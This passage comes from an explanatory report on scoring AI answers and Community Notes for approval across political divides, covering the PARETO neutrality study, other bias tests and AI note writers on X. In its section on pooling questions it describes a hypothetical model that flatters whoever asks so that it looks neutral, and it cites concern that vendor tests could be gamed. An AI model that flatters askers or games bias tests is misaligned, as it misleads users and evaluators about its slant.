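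Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm on data from the pilot's first 45 weeks, in which 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes and 7,544 people rated them. They then tested the selected notes on Twitter users who weren't Birdwatch contributors. They randomly assigned respondents to three groups. One group saw only potentially misleading tweets, and another saw the tweets with their notes. Both said whether they agreed with a statement summarising each tweet's main claim. The third group also saw the tweets with their notes, but said whether the notes were helpful.

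The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, drawn from the top-ranked notes of eight algorithms. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, the same as for all the survey's notes combined. The matrix factorisation notes also scored higher on helpfulness than the baselines, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. A bridging method should produce this larger gain among Republicans if the old rule had favoured notes that Democrats liked.

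A second survey, in April 2022, had 15,935 respondents and covered 46 new notes. Agreement with the tweets fell by about 26%, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Of all respondents, 64% found the notes chosen by the algorithm helpful.

These results support the claim that the selected notes inform people, but they are weaker evidence that bridging selects better notes than a supermajority does. The team also used the December survey to choose among the algorithms, so the winner's 41% is probably partly due to luck. The April survey tested the chosen algorithm afresh, but included no notes picked by the 84% rule for comparison. The direct comparison therefore rests on one survey with 38 notes, analysed by the company that built the system (although the analyst had not directly developed the algorithm). A later experiment on the live platform found that people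 who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts, but it compared notes with no notes, so it provides little evidence about how to choose them.

A high item intercept also doesn't guarantee equal approval. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes at least somewhat helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The notes would get roughly 0.50 if scored by the lower of the two parties' approval. Some gap is to be expected, because the model's line need not match party membership and the survey respondents were not the raters whose ratings selected the notes. But someone who wants an AI answer to reach a stated level of approval on each side should check those two levels directly, because the intercept doesn't measure them.

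The surveys' measure may not carry over well to AI answers either. The surveys tested whether a note made people less likely to believe a misleading claim. That effect is a reasonable aim for an answer about a disputed fact, but with an answer about gun control there may be no claim to correct.

### What scoring AI answers this way would take

The method only works if many people rate overlapping sets of items, which is the main obstacle to using it on chatbot answers. A popular post on X brings hundreds of people to the same note. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each request, and usually only the person who asked sees it. A thumbs-down from that person could mean that the answer was bad, that the person is hard to please, or that the answer favored a viewpoint they oppose. The method needs other ratings of the same answer, and other ratings by the same person, to tell these apart.

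A lack of overlap between groups of raters can also produce false agreement. Suppose one set of people rates only the first half of a collection of answers, and another set rates only the second half. The model can find a line of disagreement within each half, but the ratings don't show which end of one line matches which end of the other. Liberals could get positive scores in the first half and negative scores in the second. If both sets later rate the same new answer, support from liberals in both could look like support from opposite sides. This problem has occurred in Community Notes, where the factors for groups of raters with few notes in common could flip relative to each other from one run to the next. X now fits the model to one group of raters first and uses the result as the starting point for everyone else.

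The overlap needed between raters is large for ordinary chatbot feedback but modest for a planned evaluation. After Wojcik and colleagues dropped the notes and raters with the fewest ratings, 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings remained. Each note had 18 ratings on average and each rater had given 38, but only about 0.5% of the possible pairs of note and rater had a rating. Two raters who each picked 38 notes at random would have only 0.2 notes in common on average. The model can still compare them through chains of other raters who have rated some of the same notes.

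An evaluator could match those numbers with 500 raters who each judge 40 answers from a fixed set of 1,000, which gives an average of 20 ratings per answer. It would make sense to show everyone the same ten answers first, chosen because they are likely to divide people. A rating of an answer about boiling an egg may reveal whether the rater is strict, but almost nothing about their politics. The other 30 could come from the rest of the set at random. Random assignment would improve on Community Notes, because raters could no longer seek out the items they expect to dislike.

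Inferring viewpoints from ratings is more useful for a mixed set of prompts, where nobody knows beforehand what will divide the raters. When the dispute is known in advance, asking one survey question takes less effort and is less error-prone than estimating a factor from dozens of ratings. Stray and colleagues collected about 19 ratings per answer, similar to the Birdwatch average, but they didn't need to infer participants' positions because they had asked for them.

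Even then, an evaluator couldn't reuse the threshold of 0.40, because it suits X's raters and penalties. A different pool judging a different kind of text would need its own threshold, preferably one checked against the actual approval on each side. When a new version of the AI model produces new answers, the evaluator can reuse the estimates of the raters' viewpoints if the same raters return, but every new answer still needs ratings from both ends of the line.

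## Do people who disagree on politics approve of the same AI answers?

Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on political issues and what they thought of AI answers, and released the results in May 2026 as a dataset called PARETO. On each of its 20 issues, at least one kind of AI answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. So people who disagree on an issue can approve of the same answer, although their approval was fairly mild and nobody checked whether the answers were accurate.

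### How the study worked

The issues were policies that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control, mass deportation and school vouchers. For each one, Stray and colleagues collected ten questions, nearly all from posts on the discussion site Reddit. Two were neutral, and the other eight leaned for or against the policy, four of them strongly. One strongly charged question on health care compares government-funded doctor's visits with a trip to the vehicle licensing office.

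Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote a default answer, with instructions only on length and formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer. For the balanced answer, it had to shorten the two arguments to paragraphs of equal length and add a brief opening and a closing sentence or two about the trade-offs. The argument in favour came first for half of the questions on each issue.

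Participants each got four issues at random. For each issue, they stated their position, then read one question with one answer, without knowing which model had written the answer. They rated their agreement with seven statements. Five were about the answer: they approved of it, it was fair, it was biased against their view, it included their view, and it summarised the issue well. The other two were about whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. Participants gave 208,152 ratings in total and wrote a comment on every answer they read.

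The study assigned answers to participants at random, so differences in approval between two kinds of answer can't come from who chose to read them. Contributors to Community Notes, by contrast, choose which notes to rate.

### What each side approved of

The table shows average approval over all 20 issues. "Conservative side" means the position that conservatives more often take on that issue, whatever the participant's general politics.

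| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the Pareto frontier | Issues at maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
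| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

The balanced answer was on the frontier for 85% of issues and reached maximum equal approval on 60%. The same model's default answers had the largest liberal lean of the five. Asking it for balance raised approval on the conservative side by 0.08 and lowered it on the liberal side by only 0.03, so a developer can remove most of this lean with instructions alone.

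Four of the five models leaned liberal by default. Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but its answers got much lower approval. Its gap was small partly because its leans on different issues cancelled out. Grok's answers did better with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. If we score each issue by the approval of whichever side approved less, Claude's default averages 0.63, close to the 0.67 for the answer GPT wrote specifically to be balanced, and Grok averages 0.56. On school vouchers and free-speech protection for hate speech, most of the default answers did better with the conservative side.

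Each side's approval was 0.06 lower on average, or about 8%, for the balanced answer than for an argument for its own side. Stray and colleagues use this drop to measure how tempting it would be to leave a balanced model for one that agrees with you. The drop was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% on the conservative side of abortion and by 14% on the liberal side of moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of the other side appearing at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

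The average loss of 0.06 looks bigger when compared with the range of scores people actually gave. Participants rated arguments for the opposing side 0.47 or 0.48, close to the midpoint of the scale, and arguments for their own side about 0.75. The loss is more than a fifth of that 0.27 difference.

On this scale, 0.50 stands for "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 for "agree". A score of 0.60 is therefore less than halfway between the two, and does not mean that 60% of people approve. The balanced answer's 0.68 is also short of "agree". The best answers reached 0.70 on both sides for hate speech and school vouchers, while abortion and health care were among the hardest issues.

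However, few readers strongly disliked the balanced answers. Only 4% of those who read them gave an average of 0.25 or less across the seven statements, compared with 14% of those who read the one-sided arguments. If the aim is for both sides to keep using the same source of information, avoiding strong objections may matter more than generating enthusiasm.

Answers to charged questions got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially when they were default answers. This may be because a charged question reveals what the asker believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints when given a user's belief. An answer that favors the asker's view would please people who share it but annoy others.

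### What the design can and cannot support

Each answer had too few readings to judge alone, so Stray and colleagues pooled the ten questions on each issue. The averages over all 20 issues use about 3,700 readings for each kind of answer, so GPT's liberal lean of 0.12 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The winner on any single issue is less certain, because each side's score on an issue has a standard error of roughly 0.03. A repeat of the study could plausibly give the balanced answer a few more or fewer than its 12 wins.

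Pooling questions can also make a flattering model look neutral. Suppose a model always agrees with whoever is asking. On four charged liberal questions it scores 0.80 with liberals and 0.50 with conservatives, and on four charged conservative questions the scores are reversed. Both sides average 0.65, even though every answer was one-sided. Maximum equal approval is defined for each question separately, so this model should fail. The published data include each question's leaning, so one could check for this by pooling the liberal and conservative questions separately.

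The estimate of the loss from balance is weaker than the estimate of approval. The survey asked participants to imagine that an AI had given a response, so they were judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who has just typed an angry question of their own may be less patient with a paragraph for the other side. Participants also never compared two answers to the same question, so we can't infer from the 8% loss how many people would switch to a partisan model if one were easily available.

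GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced and one-sided answers, so the study can't show whether other models would write better or worse ones. It also can't show how much of the result comes from the four-paragraph format. The default answers differed from what most users see, because the researchers limited their length, turned off the models' reasoning and removed most of the formatting. Developers have since released successors to all five models, so the ranking is out of date. The finding that a model's political lean depends heavily on its instructions is more likely to last.

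The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, aiming for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The liberal and moderate quotas filled within days, so the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more conservatives. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40. Age, sex, ethnicity and employment made little difference to approval once the analysis accounted for people's positions and the kind of answer.

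That is reassuring, but conservatives who take online surveys may still be more tolerant of liberal arguments than other conservatives are, and scoring the sides separately doesn't correct for that. Everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so the results may not apply to countries with different disputes or more than two main camps.

### Why approval might count as neutrality

The idea of maximum equal approval predates PARETO. Stray (2025) arrived at it in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* by rejecting two more obvious definitions.

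A neutral AI may sometimes change a person's political views, because some people ought to change their minds when they learn something new. A developer could train a model to prevent this by measuring voting intentions before and after conversations and penalising any shift. But the model would then have to hide good arguments, or argue back whenever a user began to reconsider.

The other is that a neutral AI should be objective and stick to the facts. An accurate answer can still mislead through its choice of examples or by leaving out something important. A 150-word answer omits most of the relevant facts, and an instruction to be objective doesn't specify which ones to keep.

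An AI can also refuse to answer. Stray and colleagues accept that refusing can be a form of neutrality, but a refusal that shows no political lean may still satisfy nobody.

Stray instead starts from Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing, under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they disagree with each other. A survey of both sides can measure this. The approach also avoids a common objection, set out in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, that true neutrality is unattainable because training data contain biases and even a moderate position is a political position. Maximum equal approval requires only the text that opposed readers can best accept, and that text may have a viewpoint.

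How much people who disagree on politics can accept may vary a lot. People with strong views tend to see even careful, balanced news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Stray speculated that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. That answer would still be neutral in his sense, because he defines the neutral answer as the one with the highest equal approval available, however low.

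The PARETO experiment asked raters a different question from the one Stray proposed. He wanted to ask whether an answer fairly represents a person's view among others, and explicitly not whether it is the text they want. The main PARETO results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the question he wanted to avoid. People can rate an answer lower on this measure because it includes their opponents' views, which may explain much of the loss on abortion.

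PARETO participants also rated whether each answer was fair. On average, these ratings fell by 2% or less from a one-sided answer to a balanced one, so people found an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that gave both sides equal space. One person's sense of fairness is therefore a poor test of whether an answer is one-sided. If the method works, it is because people on the other side rate the same answer.

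Stray and colleagues defend plain approval because all seven statements correlated with one another and led to similar conclusions. Approval also tended to go with trusting the AI and wanting to use it again, which fits their view that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust.

### Is it false balance?

Giving two positions equal space can mislead readers when one has much better evidence. Stray replies that the people who hold the views are equal, not the views themselves. Stray and colleagues add that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and that disputes about facts are often about which sources to trust. A position is included in the answer because enough people hold it, whether or not it is a plausible argument.

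Few participants complained about false balance. A language model sorted the comments of people who strongly disliked an answer, and it found this complaint in 10% of the comments on balanced answers and 6% of those on default answers. Because so few people strongly disliked the balanced answers, the 10% amounts to only about 15 of some 3,700 readers. At least three times as many called the balanced answer one-sided, as expected from the hostile media effect.

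The small number of complaints is weak evidence that false balance didn't occur, because the readers it harms most don't know that the evidence is lopsided and are the least likely to complain.

A related worry is that an AI that explains dangerous ideas will spread them. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough supporters to be a recognisable side has already spread, and that people who are shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Their position is a reasonable default for the 20 issues they studied, but someone still has to decide what counts as an exception.

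### Does approval favour accurate answers?

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. In an appendix, Stray and colleagues suggest that their rule will still push AI models towards accuracy. They reason that each side will object to its opponents' misleading arguments and to weak arguments for its own position, so an answer that both sides accept should contain the strongest fair case for each. They present this as a hypothesis for future work, and PARETO does not test it.

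Even when questions are about values, the answers can contain factual claims. An answer on a $15 minimum wage will probably include claims about jobs and prices, and a reader's approval may depend on those claims being right. The researchers didn't ask participants whether anything in the answers was true, or check the answers against evidence.

The comments suggest that tone mattered more to readers than accuracy did. A language model sorted the comments, and among those from people who liked a balanced answer, 88% praised its respectful, neutral tone and 66% praised its balanced presentation. Only 13% mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 24% for default answers, and 3% mentioned evidence such as data or sources.

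A more basic difficulty with the hypothesis is that the score can't distinguish an objection to a falsehood from an objection to an unwelcome fact. Suppose a balanced answer contains a false claim that hurts side B. If people on side B recognise the error, they mark the answer down, and the rule works as intended. If nobody recognises it, the answer passes. But people on side B may also mark an answer down if the claim is true and they dislike it. Training on the score could therefore push a model towards accuracy or away from it.

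An experiment could show which effect is stronger. Researchers would add one sentence to each of a set of balanced answers, choosing at random between a false claim and a true but unwelcome one. If approval fell much further for the answers with false claims, the hypothesis would have some support.

Stray and colleagues point to research in which political motives helped people who were checking facts together. But fact-checkers set out to find errors, whereas PARETO's participants gave their opinions on four AI answers in a survey that the researchers expected to take about ten minutes. The benefits seen in fact-checking, including on Community Notes, may not carry over to people reacting to an AI answer.

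### Does it protect the status quo?

Treating two sides equally can favour whichever is already more powerful. Legal scholars have made this criticism of formal equality in general, and Stray and colleagues offer three replies. First, minorities often have less power, and equal approval gives each member of the smaller side more influence over the result. Second, openly favouring one side would drive the other towards a different source of information and make every other dispute harder to settle. Third, people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

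The reply about minorities works only when the smaller side is also the weaker one, and people who oppose higher taxes on the wealthy may be a minority without being powerless. The argument about keeping everyone on the same source is stronger, but it is about trust rather than justice. Stray and colleagues accept that unequal weights might sometimes be better and leave the question open.

Existing opinion also determines which positions PARETO includes, because its sides come from questions that polling organisations already ask. On gun control, participants had to choose between stricter measures and protecting broad Second Amendment rights. Someone who wanted both had to pick one, and no side would represent a reform that almost nobody supports yet. A model trained on these approvals would represent the current debate well, but the training would do little to reward ideas from outside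 that debate.

### What other tests count as success

These choices matter in practice because governments and companies already promise neutral AI. In July 2025 the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Brookings, it is meant to limit government purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind a study of perceived slant, notes that the administration didn't explain how to define or measure ideological bias. The available tests measure quite different things.

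| Test | Who judges | When an answer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PARETO | People on each side of the issue | Both sides approve about equally, and no alternative pleases one more without displeasing the other |
| Perceived slant | The general public, including both parties | Readers don't see it as favouring Democrats or Republicans |
| OvertonScore | People who share each viewpoint | Every group feels that the answer represents its view |
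| OpenAI's test | A language model | The grader finds none of five listed faults |

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans anonymous answers from two models and asked about the answers' partisan lean. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, and Stanford GSB reports that they agreed on this for nearly all models on 18 of the 30 questions. The researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were measuring how users perceive the models' default answers, regardless of what the companies intended.

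These results agree with PARETO in two respects. OpenAI's models appeared the most slanted, and GPT had the largest gap among PARETO's default answers. An instruction to be neutral also reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. But an answer can seem unslanted because it says almost nothing, so a refusal could pass this test while scoring poorly on approval. The test also groups people by party, so it can miss a slant on an issue that divides people within each party.

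Coverage is a more demanding standard. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, start from the Overton window, the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. They calculate what fraction of those views an answer represents:

coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints in the window

To find the viewpoints, researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their opinions on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on what other participants had written. Software then grouped people who voted alike, much as Polis does. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their view, from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counts as represented in an answer if the people in its group rate that answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage of these viewpoints over all the questions.

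The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, out of 1.00. These scores look much worse than PARETO's result partly because of the pass mark, which was a rating of 4 out of 5. That is equivalent to 0.75 on PARETO's scale, where the balanced answers averaged 0.68 and 0.69, so the average balanced answer would have failed with both sides. The comparison is rough because feeling represented and approving are different reactions.

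The number of groups also matters. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints where PARETO has two sides. In their example, an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but rises to 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by its number of supporters. Unlike PARETO, grouping people by viewpoint doesn't force those with mixed views onto one side, but the groups can become very small. Each question had about 60 participants, so a viewpoint held by 5% has about three supporters.

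Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives to an answer always improves its OvertonScore, whereas their own measure reflects how much each addition lowers approval from other groups and lengthens the answer. Coverage also doesn't penalise views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing it with validity, the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people support. An answer with all six views that people hold on gun control and four invented ones would have coverage of 1.00 but validity of 0.60.

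OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the 15 political questions that the two studies shared, but it ranked as the second most slanted model in the slant study. Across seven models, higher coverage tended to go with greater perceived slant (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a possible trade-off between the two, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time.

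Developers mostly use their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst average for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias.

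Like PARETO, this test found that models handle charged questions less well than neutral ones. Its list of faults also gives developers something specific to fix, which an approval score doesn't. However, the grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, and it applied standards that OpenAI wrote. Brookings criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing too little about their tests for outsiders to judge whether a model could game them. A low score also doesn't guarantee equal approval. An answer might have none of the five faults and still appeal more to liberals because of the considerations it puts first.

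Meta's Llama 4 and the older Llama 3.3 rank differently depending on whether the measure is political lean or the number of viewpoints represented. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean at half the rate of Llama 3.3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 represented more viewpoints than Llama 4, on both political and non-political questions.

Using a language model as the judge is attractive because asking thousands of people is slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their participants' ratings, and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept the human scores for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves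 from seventh place to first, so a developer who relied on these predictions to choose the model that best represents people's views could have chosen one that people ranked near the bottom.

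## How does AI-written text fare with a live crowd of opposed raters?

Computer programs have been able to propose notes on Community Notes since September 2025. People still do all the rating, and a program's note needs the same support from both sides as a human's. The system therefore now tests AI-written text for cross-viewpoint agreement every day. In the most careful comparison so far, left-leaning and neutral raters clearly preferred AI notes to human ones, and right-leaning raters liked them at least as much. But most notes, whether AI or human, never get a verdict, so the published success rates are easy to misread.

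### How programs write notes

X calls these programs AI note writers, and developers connect them through a public interface. Miller, Baxter and four colleagues (2026), all of whom work on Community Notes, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

A new writer first submits 50 notes for automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model trained on past ratings also has to predict that enough of the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

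hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The main calculation excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict.

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose posts from lists that X supplies. A post gets onto a list when users request a note or ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The shortest list has the roughly 430 posts a day with the most requests, and the longest has about 24,000. Raters can see from a label which notes AI wrote.

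The Community Writer, an AI writer that Miller's team built and runs through the same public interface, wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that appeared in public. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI writers had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but people may not have got round to those posts.

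### One AI writer against human contributors

Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI note writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They reported the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and presented them at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* One model (Grok-4-fast) searched the web and X for evidence. Another (GPT-5-mini) decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker instructed the models to use sources from across the political spectrum and to write notes that people with different viewpoints would approve.

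The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Only 814 of the posts had a human note, so the two groups of notes were not fully matched by post. Li and Bakker later repeated the main analyses on those 814 posts alone.

They grouped raters by the viewpoint factor that the Community Notes algorithm infers from past ratings. Raters below −0.15 counted as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning, and the rest as neutral. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

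| Raters | Human notes | AI notes, all posts | AI notes, posts that also had a human note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 68.1% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Neutral | 76.8% | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| Right-leaning | 67.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% |

Every group of raters rated AI notes higher than human notes. On posts with both kinds of note, AI notes scored 72% and human notes 67% with the side that liked each kind less. Human notes appealed almost equally to both sides, but AI notes scored about nine points higher than human notes on the left and five points higher on the right, so they appealed slightly more to the left.

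The advantage on the right is also less secure than it appears in the table. Li and Bakker fitted a statistical model to the individual ratings that allows for lenient raters and differences between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes with left-leaning and neutral raters, but only 0.01 higher with right-leaning ones. In a second version, which treats viewpoint as a continuous position, the estimated AI advantage disappears at a factor of about 0.55 and reverses further right. Such a curve is least reliable at its ends, but strongly right-leaning raters may well have preferred the human notes.

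The difference was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these 21,978 cases, the two ratings were identical. The AI note got the better rating in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and these suggest why AI notes did well. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters gave good sources as a reason in 58% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51% for human notes. In critical ratings, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15% against 22%), but more often said that the note wasn't needed (37% against 26%). This often happened when the writer had corrected a joke. Critical raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. As in the PARETO survey, tone seems to have mattered a lot.

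The advantage was largest for posts about health, at 0.17. It was 0.11 for posts about politics and elections, and close to zero for posts containing AI-generated images or video, which the writer had no special tools to detect.

### Why late notes look worse than they are

On the platform itself, human notes still appeared in public more often than AI notes (18.0% against 13.1%). But the AI notes were also less likely to end up as Not Helpful (1.1% against 4.1%), and their average helpfulness score was about the same, so it isn't clear that raters liked them less.

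Timing explains much of the gap. An AI writer can't write a note until enough users have flagged the post, and on posts with both human and AI notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. An earlier note is visible for longer and appears higher in the list, so more people rate it. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score even if its raters are just as pleased. According to Li and Bakker, the algorithm applies one fixed penalty to each note's intercept, however many ratings the note has. With only a few ratings, the penalty keeps the intercept close to zero. (If the penalty counted once for every rating, the number of ratings would hardly matter.)

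Suppose the penalty weighs as much as three ratings, and everyone on both sides rates a note 0.50 above what the model would otherwise predict. With n ratings, the intercept is then

0.50 × n / (n + 3)

which gives 0.31 for five ratings, 0.40 for twelve and 0.47 for 51. Unanimous support from five people, the formal minimum, would therefore leave the note short of the usual threshold of 0.40. Miller and colleagues say that in practice a note needs about ten ratings.

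Li and Bakker corrected for this in several ways. They compared only notes with at least 30 ratings, and then only notes that people and the AI writer had posted within an hour of each other. Their main correction used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post, so all the notes on that post had the same raters. They then reran the scoring algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes.

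| Share of notes that reach Helpful | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes posted within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Same raters for every note on a post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The percentages in the last row are low because each note kept only about eight ratings. None of the differences in the last three rows is statistically significant. However, AI notes had a slightly higher average score in the same-raters comparison, at 0.21 against 0.18, and that difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010).

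So the corrections remove the human lead, but they don't show that AI notes are more likely to appear. The 30-rating cut-off is also imperfect, because a better note may attract more ratings. The same-raters comparison is the most convincing, because its raters had much the same political leanings and leniency as raters in general. It suggests that this AI writer's notes won over both sides about as well as human notes did, and perhaps slightly better.

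### All the AI writers together

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) seems to show a much larger AI advantage. R Street, a US think tank that favours light regulation, analysed all 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). X displayed 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from February to early May 2026.

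R Street's results probably differ from the field study's mainly because of the choice of posts. R Street compared AI notes, written on posts that users had flagged, with human notes on any post. In the field study, human notes on the posts the AI writer had chosen appeared 18.0% of the time, which is twice R Street's average for people. Notes on flagged posts seem more likely to succeed whoever writes them. Li and Bakker's AI writer did worse than the human notes on the same posts, but its display rate was higher than that of 85% of human writers.

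AI writers are also limited to notes that call a post misleading, whereas about 18% of human notes say the post is not misleading. This difference explains little of the gap, because even if none of those human notes had been displayed, the display rate for the other human notes would be only about 11%.

R Street argues that display rates understate the quality of notes, because so many never get enough ratings. It prefers what it calls the verdict success rate:

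verdict success rate = Helpful notes / (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

AI notes scored 88.8% on this measure and human notes 68.5%. The calculation leaves out notes without a verdict, including about four in five AI notes. R Street then applied each AI writer's rate to 7,040 notes it judged had too few ratings, and projected that 6,193 of them would appear if enough people rated them.

That projection is almost certainly far too high. In the field study, only 29% of the AI notes with at least 50 ratings appeared, and fewer than 1% were rated Not Helpful. This would give them a verdict success rate of 97%, even though about 70% had no verdict despite having plenty of ratings. R Street did exclude notes that the algorithm had already blocked for dividing raters, but nobody can tell which of the barely rated notes will prove divisive.

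The two analyses agree on what raters liked and disliked. R Street also found that raters valued the AI notes' sources and were less likely to call AI notes biased than human ones. The most common complaint was again that the note wasn't needed. It appeared in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. For example, one note correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

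Performance also varied widely between AI writers. The seven most productive all had verdict success rates above 86%, while two smaller ones had rates of 32% and 46%. A result for "AI notes" is therefore an average over different models, instructions and ways of choosing posts, and it changes as new writers join. AI wrote 12.7% of notes in March 2026, and by June the Community Writer alone wrote 41%.

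### Most notes never get a verdict

*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) looked at the first two months of AI notes and found that "well over three-quarters" of the notes since September, human and AI alike, were still unrated. "Unrated" probably means that they had no verdict, because R Street counted 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes at Needs More Ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes with that status in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, so almost half had ten or more and still lacked enough agreement. More raters would help the notes with fewer than ten ratings, but not necessarily the others.

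CJR also reported that people seemed to judge AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. This appears to contradict the 20-point gap in verdicts that R Street found in every month it studied. Both could be right if CJR was counting individual ratings, where R Street found only a modest AI advantage, but CJR gives no figures that would settle this.

Some of the AI notes were badly wrong. In October 2025, one claimed that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. Other AI notes assumed that Donald Trump was no longer president, and raters kept those from appearing too. These cases suggest that the crowd catches some false AI text, but neither CJR nor R Street systematically checked the AI notes that did appear.

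A shortage of raters can also hide improvements in AI text. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts, yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes appeared publicly. The median note had just five raters across all its versions. Only 41% of the people who rated a first draft also rated the second, so each revision needed approval from a largely new group.

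### Supernotes: picking the draft most likely to win agreement

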